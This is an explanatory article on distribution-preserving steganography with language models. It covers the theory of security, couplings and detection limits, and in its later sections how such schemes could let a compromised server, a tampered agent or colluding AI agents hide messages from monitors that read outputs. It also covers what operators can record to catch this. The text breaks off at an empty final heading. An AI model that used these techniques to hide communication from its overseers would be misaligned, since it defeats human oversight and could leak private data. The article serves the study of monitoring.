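# Distribution-Preserving Steganography and the Monitoring of AI Outputs and Agent Communication

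## What is distribution-preserving steganography?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one to conceal its existence. Herodotus describes an early example, in which the ruler Histiaeus shaved a slave's head, tattooed a message on the scalp and sent the man off once his hair had grown back. In distribution-preserving steganography, a program, now usually a language model, generates the visible text, and the hidden message influences which text it produces. Every possible text keeps exactly the probability it would have had without a hidden message. A monitor that sees only the text therefore cannot tell whether it contains a hidden message, however much computing power the monitor has.

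### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, introduced the standard story used to explain steganography. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will end the correspondence at the first sign of a code. Their letters must look ordinary and still carry the plan. Simmons recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that the problem grew out of a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The American plan needed messages with digital signatures that the Soviets could trust, and those signatures turned out to have room for hidden information.

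In the general version, Alice is the sender, Bob the receiver and the warden the monitor, and any of them may be a person or a program. The sender and receiver usually share a key made of secret random bits that the monitor lacks. A passive monitor only reads messages, while an active one may also alter or block them. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) describes postal censors in the Second World War who crossed out anything that looked sensitive and often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, just in case. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?" An active monitor can destroy a hidden message without detecting it, so proving that a message is undetectable does not prove that it will arrive.

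Encryption, unlike steganography, hides the content of a message but not the fact that somebody is sending a secret. Censors can recognise encrypted traffic and block it, as Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) gives an example of a secret that is securely encrypted but easy to detect. Suppose that honest messages are random strings of bits that always contain an even number of ones. The sender encrypts one secret bit with one random key bit, replaces the first bit of the string with the result, and adjusts the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. Someone without the key can't learn the secret bit, but can tell that there is a secret by counting the ones.

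In practice a careful sender does both, encrypting first and hiding afterwards. Encryption brings a side benefit here, because a well-encrypted message looks like a run of coin flips to anyone without the key, and much of what follows depends on that. (Watermarking, which marks a text to prove where it came from, shares some of the techniques but has another purpose.)

### How a language model writes

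A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025, *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*). The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate, much simpler program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

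Suppose the text so far is "The weather tomorrow will be", and that only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise, −log₂(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cloudy | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| wet | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The entropy of this choice is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Entropy can also be understood through coin flips. A sampler could flip a coin and choose "sunny" on heads, or flip again on tails to choose between "cloudy" and "wet". It would need 1.5 flips on average, which matches the entropy of 1.5 bits. If the three tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. If "sunny" had a probability of 96% and the others 2% each, the entropy would be only 0.28 bits.

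Ordinary text has many such near-certain spots. Norelli and Bronstein found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, gives "Caesar" a probability above 95% after the words "Gaius Julius" in a sentence about the Gallic wars. Entropy limits how much a sender can hide in a text, because a token that was certain to appear carries no information for the receiver.

### From altered text to chosen text

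The older methods hide a message by editing a finished text. Yan and colleagues list the possible edits: adding extra spaces or invisible characters, swapping in look-alike letters from other alphabets, changing American spellings to British ones, substituting synonyms, and rephrasing whole sentences. Capacity is low because few words in a sentence have a good substitute. A worse problem is that the edits make the text less like its author's normal writing.

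Suppose an author writes "big" 80% of the time and "large" the other 20%. A sender imitating this author agrees with the receiver that "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1. The secret bits are encrypted, so they behave like coin flips, and the sender uses the two words equally often. Each sentence looks normal on its own, but over 100 such choices the real author writes "large" about 20 times, give or take four, and the sender about 50 times, give or take five. A monitor who counts the words can tell the two apart. Some later synonym schemes keep the word frequencies fixed, which defeats this count, but a monitor can still check other patterns, such as which nouns "large" tends to appear next to.

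Another approach is to generate the text from scratch instead of altering an existing one. The coin-flipping sampler in the weather example works the same way wherever its random flips come from, so the flips can be the bits of an encrypted message. "Sunny" still comes up half the time, and "cloudy" and "wet" a quarter of the time each. A receiver who knows the probabilities can recover the bits from the token and decrypt the message with the key. Real probabilities are not neat halves and quarters, and the technical difficulty is fitting message bits to them without changing them. The mathematical tool for this is a coupling, a joint distribution of two variables that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

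Generating text with a language model does not by itself make a scheme distribution-preserving. Norelli and Bronstein built a scheme that hides one text inside another of the same length, and the results read plausibly. However, the hidden text determines how often the model's most probable token appears in the cover text. In a magazine article they examined, the most probable token was the correct one only about 40% of the time. A cover text that hides this article has the same 40% rate throughout, even after a phrase like "Gaius Julius", where a normal sampler would almost always choose the most probable token. On average, the cover texts therefore scored as less probable than the texts they hid, and this gap could also be measured with a different language model. The gap is modest, since individual cover texts still fell within the range of 1,000 real Reddit posts, but a distribution-preserving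 scheme leaves no such gap.

### Two definitions of security

Cachin gave "no trace" an exact meaning by treating the monitor's job as a statistical test between two hypotheses. Either the sender is honest, and the text comes from the cover distribution C, the probabilities with which an honest sender would produce each possible text. Or the sender is hiding something, and the text comes from some other distribution S. The monitor knows C, S and the whole method, and lacks only the key. The measure of security is the relative entropy between the two distributions, summed over every possible text x:

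D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [ C(x) / S(x) ]

The formula compares each text's probability under an honest sender with its probability under a hiding one, and averages the result over honest texts. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the synonym example, it is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits per word. In the weather example, it is zero if the bits look perfectly random. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

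These bits translate into error rates for the monitor, which can accuse an honest sender or miss a hidden message. Cachin shows that if the monitor must never accuse an honest sender, its chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^−ε. With ε at 0.01, it misses at least 99.3% of the time. Leaks add up over repeated messages, though, so a small leak only delays detection. After a thousand independent messages at that level, the total is 10 bits, and the guaranteed chance of escaping notice has fallen to about one in a thousand. If ε is zero, the total stays zero however many messages the monitor collects.

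Hopper and colleagues work with a weaker requirement, borrowed from cryptography. They do not ask that no test can succeed, only that no efficient one can. Their definition takes the form of a game. The warden may first collect as many honest samples as desired. Then the warden gets access to a box and may feed it secret messages of the warden's own choosing. The box either hides those messages in its output or ignores them and returns honest text, and the warden has to say which. The warden's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

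| Pr(warden answers "hidden" when the box hides) − Pr(warden answers "hidden" when it does not) |

A scheme is secure in this sense if every warden with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as the key grows. The two distributions may differ, and unlimited computation might expose the difference, but no feasible computation can detect it with more than negligible advantage.

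The weaker standard is more convenient for the sender because a short key is enough for long messages, as in everyday encryption. The textbook schemes that meet Cachin's standard use up one key bit for every hidden bit. A practical system is likely to combine the two, taking a method that would preserve the distribution exactly if its input bits were truly random and giving it bits that are generated from a short key and only look random.

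Hopper and colleagues also proved that secure steganography, as they define it, exists if and only if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. The equivalence requires that every stretch of text leave the sender some choice. Under that condition, if efficient monitors could always catch hidden messages, secure encryption would be impossible.

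### Why language models made an old idea practical

Cachin first presented his definition in 1998, but for more than twenty years it had little bearing on real text. A sender must know the cover distribution to match it exactly, and nobody can write down the probability of every letter that a prisoner might send. Cachin conceded that assuming a fixed, known distribution made the model somewhat unrealistic. The perfectly secure schemes of the time dealt with simple sources, such as uniformly random bits or, in Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, symbols drawn independently from one distribution. Hopper and colleagues required only the ability to draw samples, but the samples had to be independent draws from the same starting point. A person's second attempt at a sentence is influenced by the first, and Hopper and colleagues admitted that a human being may be unable to supply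 such samples.

In Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media at Binghamton University, said the trouble with digital media is that "you will never have that real model".

A language model computes its own distribution, token by token, as it writes. If the honest sender is the model, anyone who can run it on the same prompt with the same settings can compute the cover distribution exactly. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, used this to build what they believe is the first scheme with perfect security for arbitrary cover distributions. They tested it on GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI), a speech model and an image model, and in each case the estimated relative entropy was no larger than the rounding error of the computer's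 arithmetic. It was many orders of magnitude larger for three earlier methods that also used generative models.

On all three kinds of realistic material, the most thorough version of the new scheme carried more hidden bits per bit of available entropy than its less secure rivals, even though perfect security might be expected to reduce capacity. At that setting, however, the hiding step took roughly ten times as long as running the model. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, criticise the scheme for being slow and because the receiver sometimes recovers a wrong bit, although Schroeder de Witt and colleagues put such errors below one in a million at the setting they used. Speed has since improved. Yan and colleagues list three later schemes that also leave the distribution exactly unchanged, and they describe a steady trend towards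 lighter computation.

It is easy to overstate how much data can be hidden this way. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimated that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes, enough for a compressed picture, and Quanta Magazine repeated the figure. But the researchers measured the speech model's entropy at 0.35 bits per token. At 24,000 tokens a second, 30 seconds of speech contain about 250,000 bits of entropy, or 31 kilobytes, so the researchers probably meant 225 kilobits.

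Norelli and Bronstein raise a serious objection to formal models of steganography, which assume that somebody can quantify exactly how plausible any text is. Language models have made that assumption more realistic, but there is no bound on how wrong their estimates may be, so Norelli and Bronstein don't frame their own scheme in these terms. The objection holds when the sender wants to pass for a human writer. A warden who expects letters written by a prisoner and gets letters from GPT-2 can detect the difference whether or not they hide a message, and a proof about GPT-2's distribution doesn't prevent that. Fridrich's view is that "everything depends on what will be typical".

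The objection mostly doesn't apply to text that everyone knows a model wrote. The honest text is then whatever the model would have written, so the model's probabilities are the cover distribution, however poorly they describe human writing. Cachin's framework compares honest and hiding senders under the same outside circumstances, such as the news or the local weather, which shape the honest text and are known to all parties. For a language model, the main circumstance is the prompt. A scheme that preserves the distribution for one prompt may still be detectable if the monitor knows that the real prompt was different.

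### Oversight by reading

People who supervise AI systems get much of their evidence by reading what the systems write. Filters scan a model's answers before a user sees them, auditors read transcripts, and where several AI agents work together, a person or another model may check the messages between them. Monitors that only read are passive in the sense of the prisoners' problem, and the text is their only evidence.

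Norelli and Bronstein describe a scenario in which a company secretly sells access to an unfiltered model. The company offers the public a trusted model and hides the unfiltered model's answers inside its replies, where paying customers with the key can recover them. An inspector who reads the replies sees only compliant text. Norelli and Bronstein's own scheme would leave a statistical trace in those replies, but a distribution-preserving scheme that matched the trusted model's exact probabilities would not. In this scenario a company does the hiding and uses the model as a tool, but the definitions apply equally to any person, program or AI agent that controls the sampler's random choices.

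## Why can a monitor that knows the exact distribution not detect it?

A monitor that knows the exact distribution knows how often each possible text should appear. It can use this to detect hidden messages only if hiding them makes some texts appear more or less often than they should. A sender who shares a secret key with the receiver can avoid this, as an example with one secret bit and two words shows.

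### Two equally likely words

Suppose a model's next token is either "warm" or "mild", each with probability 1/2. The sender wants to transmit one message bit and shares one key bit with the receiver, the result of a coin flip that nobody else saw. They have agreed that the sender writes "warm" if the two bits are equal and "mild" if they differ. (This way of combining two bits is called exclusive-or, or XOR.) There are four cases.

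| Message bit | Key bit | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | warm |
| 0 | 1 | mild |
| 1 | 0 | mild |
| 1 | 1 | warm |

The receiver knows the key bit and the token, and only one row fits both. The monitor sees only the token. The key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message bit is, so "warm" and "mild" each appear half the time, as they would if the model were sending no hidden message.

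Each word is still equally likely if the message bits are lopsided. If 90% of them are 0, the four rows have probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, and "warm" still comes to 45% + 5% = 50%. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues rely on this property for the encryption step, since XOR with a truly random key makes any message look uniformly random. Even if the monitor chose the message bit, it would still see each word half the time.

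The key bit has to be fresh for every choice, though. If the sender uses one key bit for two choices in a row and the two message bits are equal, the two tokens always match, whereas two honest tokens match only half the time. A monitor can soon detect this by comparing tokens, but not by checking them one at a time, because each token on its own is still "warm" half the time. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern to make the general point that in repeated communication, the distribution of the whole transcript has to match, not just that of each message.

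A sender using a language model can meet this condition one token at a time, because the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If the sender leaves those probabilities unchanged at every step, the probability of the whole text is unchanged too.

### Unequal probabilities

Real token probabilities are seldom equal. Take a fair secret bit, which may be one bit of an encrypted message, and two possible texts: A, which an honest sender produces 2/3 of the time, and B, which makes up the other 1/3. If the sender wrote A for every 0 and B for every 1, A would appear half the time instead of two thirds, and a monitor would eventually notice. The frequencies come out right if some of the 1s also lead to A:

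| | Text A | Text B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Secret bit 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each cell gives the probability that its bit and text occur together. The row totals show that the secret bit is still fair, and the column totals show that each text is still as likely as it is in honest output. A table like this is called a coupling because its totals match the separate distributions of the bit and the text.

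The monitor sees only the column totals, but the receiver can use the individual cells to infer the bit. If the receiver sees B, the bit must have been 1. If it sees A, the bit was 0 with probability (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4. A receiver who guesses 0 after A and 1 after B is right 5/6 of the time.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a secret X and a text Y it is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair:

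I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and the choice between A and B has 0.918 bits. The joint entropy comes from the three cells that are not zero:

H(X,Y) = ½ log₂ 2 + ⅙ log₂ 6 + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.459 bits

The text therefore reveals, on average, 1 + 0.918 − 1.459 = 0.459 bits about the secret, while its distribution is unchanged.

Other tables have the same totals. An honest sender ignores the secret bit, which gives the table with 1/3 and 1/6 in each row, and the text then reveals nothing about the bit. A continuous range of couplings lies between that table and the one above, and all of them produce the same distribution of texts. Pandey and colleagues, who give the 0.459 figure for this example, prove that the information revealed can take any value from zero up to that maximum. They also prove that some coupling carries information unless the secret has just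 one possible value or the honest sender has just one possible text, so the monitor can rule out a leak by knowing the distribution of texts only in those two cases.

A sender who hides several bits at once can hide more than 0.459 bits per text. Pandey and colleagues calculate a maximum of 1.394 bits over two independent texts, or about 0.70 bits per text, for a sender who knows both secret bits before writing the first. For long messages, *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) puts the maximum under Cachin's definition of perfect security at the entropy of the honest source, which is 0.918 bits per text here. In principle, then, a sender can use all of that entropy while preserving the distribution exactly.

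### Every undetectable scheme is a coupling

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a sender who encrypts a message before hiding it can leave the distribution unchanged only by using a coupling. The hiding step is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling of the encrypted messages and the honest texts induces it, meaning that the sender picks each text with the probability that the coupling assigns to it given the encrypted message.

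Any perfectly secure procedure can be described by a table of how often each encrypted message and each text occur together, with a row for each message and a column for each text. The row totals are the probabilities of the encrypted messages, which the sender does not change. The column totals are the probabilities of the texts the sender produces, which equal the honest probabilities because the procedure is perfectly secure. The table is therefore a coupling. Conversely, if the sender starts from a coupling, its column totals are the honest probabilities by definition, so the procedure is perfectly secure.

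The theorem is useful because it is close to a restatement of the definition. A designer who wants a perfectly secure scheme can search only among tables with the right totals. Couplings exist for any two distributions, however irregular, so an undetectable scheme does not require a rare mathematical coincidence, and the monitor cannot count on a slightly odd honest distribution to rule one out.

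The same paper also proves that, among perfectly secure procedures, those that transmit the most information are exactly those that come from a minimum-entropy coupling, the table with the lowest joint entropy. Mutual information is the entropy of the encrypted message plus the entropy of the text, minus their joint entropy. The first term is fixed and perfect security fixes the second, so lowering the joint entropy is the only way to transmit more. In the example, the joint entropy is 1.918 bits for the honest sender and 1.459 bits for the best coupling, which therefore transmits the difference of 0.459 bits.

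Finding the best coupling is strongly NP-hard in general, according to *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025), so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the exact answer. This doesn't help a monitor, because fast approximate methods still produce tables with exactly the right totals. These methods come within one bit of the minimum entropy, and a sender who uses one loses some capacity but keeps perfect security. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes this as a sustained loss of capacity, and an error of one bit would exceed everything the sender could gain from a choice as small as the one between A and B. The loss matters less when the scheme couples large blocks of message bits at once.

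### What zero means for a test

Any monitor, whether a person with a checklist or a large AI model, amounts to a rule that flags each text x with some probability t(x). Its true-positive rate is the share of texts with hidden messages that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest texts that it flags. With C and S standing, as before, for the distributions of honest and hiding senders,

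true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Σ [S(x) − C(x)] t(x)

The monitor does best by flagging every text that is more likely from a hiding sender and no others. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(C, S) = ½ Σ |C(x) − S(x)|

No test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. In the earlier synonym example, the author writes "large" 20% of the time and the sender imitating that author writes it 50% of the time, so the distance for a single word is 0.3. A monitor that flags every "large" catches 50% of the sender's words and wrongly flags 20% of the author's, a difference of 30 percentage points, and no other rule for single words can do better.

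Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to relative entropy. If D is the relative entropy in nats (the unit that results from natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), then

TV(C, S) ≤ √(D/2)

The synonym sender's relative entropy of 0.28 bits is 0.19 nats, so the inequality caps the monitor's advantage at 31 percentage points, just above the true value of 30. If the relative entropy is zero, the cap is also zero. The true-positive rate then equals the false-positive rate for any rule, so a monitor that catches 90% of hidden messages must also flag 90% of honest senders.

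The same holds for a monitor that weighs evidence instead of raising alarms. Suppose it starts by assigning a 1% probability that a sender is hiding something, and updates this after each text x according to the ratio S(x)/C(x). With a perfectly secure scheme, the ratio is 1 for every text, so the probability is still 1% after a million texts. More computing power would not change the ratio. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that statistical detection may have little value within Cachin's model.

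Experiments fit the theory. Yan and Murawaki, in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, trained three classifiers to tell texts with hidden messages from a language model's ordinary output, using 5,000 pairs of texts for each of three models. On texts made with their own scheme, the classifiers were right between 47.7% and 52.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Three human evaluators were right between 46.6% and 50.6% of the time. These results add little to the theory, because the failure of a few detectors can't show that a better one would fail too, while the bound also covers detectors that nobody has built yet.

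### How a small leak adds up

Suppose instead that each text departs from the honest distribution by 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the monitor's advantage on a single text to 7 percentage points. But the departures from n independent texts add up to 0.01n nats. By Stein's lemma, the best test with a fixed false-positive rate has a miss rate that falls roughly as e^(−0.01n). After 500 texts this is e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

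The rule describes the long-run trend, but the number of texts also depends on the monitor's false alarm rate. The table compares the rule with a more careful estimate based on the normal distribution, for a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest senders.

| Texts collected | e^(−0.01n) | Miss rate, 0.01 nats per text | Miss rate, perfect scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | about 59% | 95% |
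| 500 | 0.7% | about 6% | 95% |
| 800 | 0.03% | about 0.9% | 95% |

So this monitor would need about 800 texts to bring its misses below 1%, and a stricter one would need more. Against the perfect scheme, it misses 95% of cases no matter how many texts it examines, because it flags hidden messages at the same 5% rate as innocent text.

Real computers round numbers, so they can't achieve a relative entropy of exactly zero, but the error is too small for a monitor to exploit in practice. Double-precision arithmetic, the common standard for scientific calculation, has a rounding error of about one part in 10¹⁶. If a scheme leaked 10⁻¹⁶ nats per token, the monitor would need 5 × 10¹⁶ tokens to accumulate the 5 nats that the leaky scheme leaks in 500 texts. At a million tokens per second, that would take about 1,600 years.

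### Perfect and computational security

All of this assumes the sender and receiver share enough truly random bits for every choice. A practical system instead stretches a short key, perhaps 128 bits, with a program called a pseudorandom generator.

The guarantee then no longer holds against a monitor with unlimited computing power. Suppose the key and the message determine all of the sender's choices, and the monitor knows or has guessed the message. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the sender can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different texts for that message. If the honest model's texts have about 1,000 bits of entropy, it can produce roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, almost none of which the hiding sender could produce. The monitor could try every key, check whether the text it sees is one the hiding sender could have produced, and almost never be wrong. Cachin's measure of security, relative entropy, takes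 its worst possible value for this scheme, infinity, because the honest model can produce texts that the hiding sender cannot.

No real monitor can carry out that search. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to get through them. A monitor that could efficiently detect the hidden messages some other way could also be used to tell the generator's output from true randomness, which cryptographers design generators to prevent. Someone could run the scheme on bits from an unknown source and give the resulting texts to the monitor. If the bits were truly random, the texts would follow the honest distribution exactly and the monitor would do no better than chance, whereas it would do better if the bits came from the generator. The monitor's advantage can therefore be no larger than the best feasible advantage against the generator.

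This is computational security, and it depends on the security of the generator. *A One-time Stegosystem and Applications to Efficient Covert Communication* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme that can give either guarantee. In its basic form, the scheme resists monitors with unlimited computing power, and the paper measures its efficiency by key length relative to message length. Combining it with a pseudorandom generator allows longer messages, but security is then only computational.

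For oversight, the difference is small as long as the pseudorandom generator remains secure, because a monitor with any realistic amount of computing power cannot detect the hidden messages in either case. If someone later breaks the generator, old texts that the monitor has stored become detectable. Texts from a perfectly secure scheme with a truly random key would stay undetectable, because they have exactly the same distribution as texts without hidden messages.

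### What the published schemes guarantee

Designers use "provably secure" for schemes with rather different guarantees. The second column of the table shows whether each scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged at every token, according to the 2026 survey by Yan and colleagues.

| Scheme | Token probabilities unchanged? | Guarantee | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor (2021) | No | Computational, according to its designers | Rounded probabilities leave a measurable difference |
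| iMEC (2022) | Yes | Perfect if the encrypted message is truly random | The receiver may recover a wrong bit |
| Discop (2023) | Yes | Zero relative entropy with truly random shared numbers | Carries little where one token dominates |
| SparSamp (2025) | Yes | Zero relative entropy with truly random shared numbers | Leaves 2–4% of the entropy unused |
| Rotation range coding (2026) | Yes | Zero relative entropy per token with truly random shared numbers | The proof is loose about where the text ends |

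iMEC is the scheme that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built on their theorem, and rotation range coding is Yan and Murawaki's. With a short key and a generator, the guarantee for all four schemes marked "yes" becomes computational. Their reservations, apart from the last, concern how much the receiver gets, and give the monitor no help.

Meteor is harder to classify. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) describes its output as provably indistinguishable from ordinary model output. *SparSamp* (2025) objects that Meteor truncates the model's probabilities because of limited numerical precision, which may weaken its security. Yan and Murawaki measured an average departure from the model's distribution of 0.042 bits per token on GPT-2, which adds up to 5 nats after about 170 tokens. On Llama 2 7B, a larger model, the departure was 0.012 bits per token, and reaching 5 nats would take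 about 580 tokens.

These measurements compare Meteor with a sampler that uses the model's full probabilities. If the honest sender's sampler truncated its probabilities the way Meteor does, the difference caused by truncation would disappear. The designers' claim and the measured leak can therefore both be true only if they refer to different honest senders. A monitor that knows how the honest sampler works can tell which comparison applies.

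Schemes marked "no" in the table can also leak very different amounts. The survey gives the same mark to adaptive dynamic grouping, an older scheme for which Yan and Murawaki measured only 0.00016 bits of leakage per token on GPT-2. A monitor would need about 45,000 tokens to accumulate 5 nats from it.

The zeros that Yan and Murawaki report for the other four schemes rest on proofs about individual tokens, which don't cover when a text ends. The sender in their own scheme stops as soon as the text determines the whole message, while an honest model stops for other reasons, such as reaching the end of its answer. Their proof compares hidden-message texts with honest texts of the same length. It leaves out the stopping rule on the grounds that a monitor can't efficiently work out the rule's effect without details of the model, but a monitor that knows the exact distribution has those details.

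A monitor that knows the exact distribution could add up the surprise of every token in a text. For a 128-bit message, the sender's rule ends the text at around the point where the total reaches 128 bits, so the sender's texts should end near the same total. The totals for honest texts of similar length should vary much more. The classifiers in Yan and Murawaki's experiment were unlikely to detect this pattern, because each pair of texts had the same length and the classifiers did not receive the generating model's probabilities. Only the point where the text ends would reveal the sender, since the choice of tokens before it would still look normal. The survey lists abrupt termination among the field's open engineering problems.

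## What does a hidden channel need, and who has it?

The proof that a monitor can't detect a distribution-preserving scheme by reading the text assumes four things. The text must be unpredictable enough to carry a message, and the sender must be able to influence the random choices that produce it. The receiver must share something with the sender that the monitor lacks, and the text must arrive unchanged. Some parties meet these conditions easily, but a model writing under ordinary supervision usually doesn't.

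### Four requirements

The entropy of the text limits the size of a hidden message, so the sender needs some choice in what to write. How much choice there is depends on the subject and on the operator's settings. Most samplers have a temperature setting, which controls how strongly they favour the most probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always picks the most probable token, so an honest sender has only one possible reply to each prompt. A sender who wants to hide a message and still look honest has to send that same reply.

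The sender also needs influence over the random choices. The sampler derives its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. These numbers play the same role as the coin flips in the weather example, and whoever supplies them decides the tokens without changing the probabilities.

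A program can also influence the output after the model has finished, by choosing which of several replies to send. Pandey and colleagues therefore treat prompting, sampling, decoding and output selection as parts of a single sender. A trusted sampler gives little protection if an untrusted program chooses the final reply.

The receiver usually has to share more than a key with the sender. In the standard setting that Yan and colleagues describe, the receiver recovers the message by recomputing the sender's probabilities, which requires the same model and the same prompt. If the two parties fix one prompt in advance, all their messages have to suit it. If they change the prompt each time, the sender has to get the new one to the receiver by another route, which they must also protect. They don't always have to agree on a key beforehand, because schemes without one are possible in theory if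 the text has enough entropy, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) notes in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*.

The text must also reach the receiver unchanged. The probabilities at each position depend on every earlier token, so one changed word can make the receiver's calculations wrong for everything after it.

### Who meets them

| | Unpredictable text | Control of the draw | Shared with the receiver | Text arrives intact |
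|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised inference server | Plenty, over many replies | Full | Key, model and prompt | Usually |
| Tampered agent program | Often little per message | Full, over its own messages | A key or convention, if the receiver cooperates | Depends on what lies between the agents |
| Person with downloadable weights | As much as the occasion allows | Full | Whatever the two people arrange | Often not, on social networks |
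| Model behind a trusted sampler | As much as its replies contain | None | Only what its training or prompt provides | As for any reply |

An inference server is a machine that runs a model for customers. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs the sampler. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out that a compromised server could leak the weights, customers' private prompts or any other data in ordinary-looking replies. The server's owner can monitor and limit its output but can't shut it off, because the server has to answer customers. The receiver can be a customer, who already knows the prompt.

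Pandey and colleagues describe a tampered agent program. A personal assistant on a user's device can read emails and health records, and it passes routine tasks to a cloud agent that doesn't need that private data. An attacker who has altered the assistant's software could make its messages depend on whether a private record contains a particular diagnosis. Because the software controls the sampling and the choice of reply, the cloud agent could learn the diagnosis from a message that never mentions it. An attacker might instead use indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in a document that the assistant reads. This gives the attacker less control, because the instructions influence the model but do not change the sampler.

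A person who downloads an open model controls every step, and so does a friend who downloads the same one. They need no special hardware. Norelli and Bronstein used an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop to hide a text the length of a paper's abstract in seconds. Their scheme doesn't preserve the distribution, but it needs the same kind of access to the model's probabilities as the schemes that do. The person lacks a good setting, though, because the platform that delivers the text may alter it, and readers there probably expect a human author.

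### A model that doesn't draw its own tokens

A model whose operator runs a trusted sampler is the sender least able to use a hidden channel, because the operator's program chooses the random numbers that select each token. In the earlier example, an honest model gives "warm" and "mild" a probability of 1/2 each, and the message bit and key bit together determine which word to send. A compromised server would replace the coin flip and leave the probabilities unchanged. The model can't replace the coin flip, so to send "warm" reliably, it has to raise that word's probability from 1/2 to nearly 1.

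A monitor that reads only the text still can't detect this, because the random key bit keeps the two words equally frequent. But the sampler receives the probabilities before it draws, so the operator can record them and see that one word was nearly certain where an honest model would have split the probability between the two.

The model could shift the probabilities less, but then it would also convey less. If it gives the word it wants a probability of 75%, the receiver gets the wrong bit a quarter of the time, and each choice conveys 0.19 bits instead of 1. At 60%, this falls to 0.03 bits. The trade-off follows from the definition of mutual information. Let X be the text and Z the message and key together. Then

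I(Z;X) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text as the monitor sees it, which a distribution-preserving sender keeps the same as an honest model's. The second is the average entropy of the probabilities that the sampler receives. The hidden message can't carry more bits than the difference, so every hidden bit removes at least one bit of entropy from the probabilities in the operator's record. If a model used all the available entropy, each recorded distribution would put all its probability on one token. A sender who controls the draw doesn't reduce the recorded entropy, because the probabilities stay exactly as an honest model would have set them.

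A single sharp probability doesn't prove that a model is hiding a message, because honest models are also nearly certain at many positions. To notice missing entropy, the operator needs to compare the record with a baseline, such as an earlier version of the model or the same model run with the private information removed from its prompt. The monitor that Pandey and colleagues study can't make either comparison, because it sees only messages and has no trusted way to query the sender's probabilities.

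The model would also have to do much of the work internally, including encrypting the message and estimating what its probabilities would have been without the secret. Schroeder de Witt (2023), in the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, said that models of the time did such things poorly and were unlikely to sustain provably secure schemes without external tools. An agent that can run code and query another model's probabilities is not confined to the trusted sampler, and Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, conclude that the main remaining barrier is agreeing on a scheme and key. However, the resulting text follows the other model's distribution, so a monitor that knows how the agent's own model writes may notice the difference.

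### How much a reply can hold

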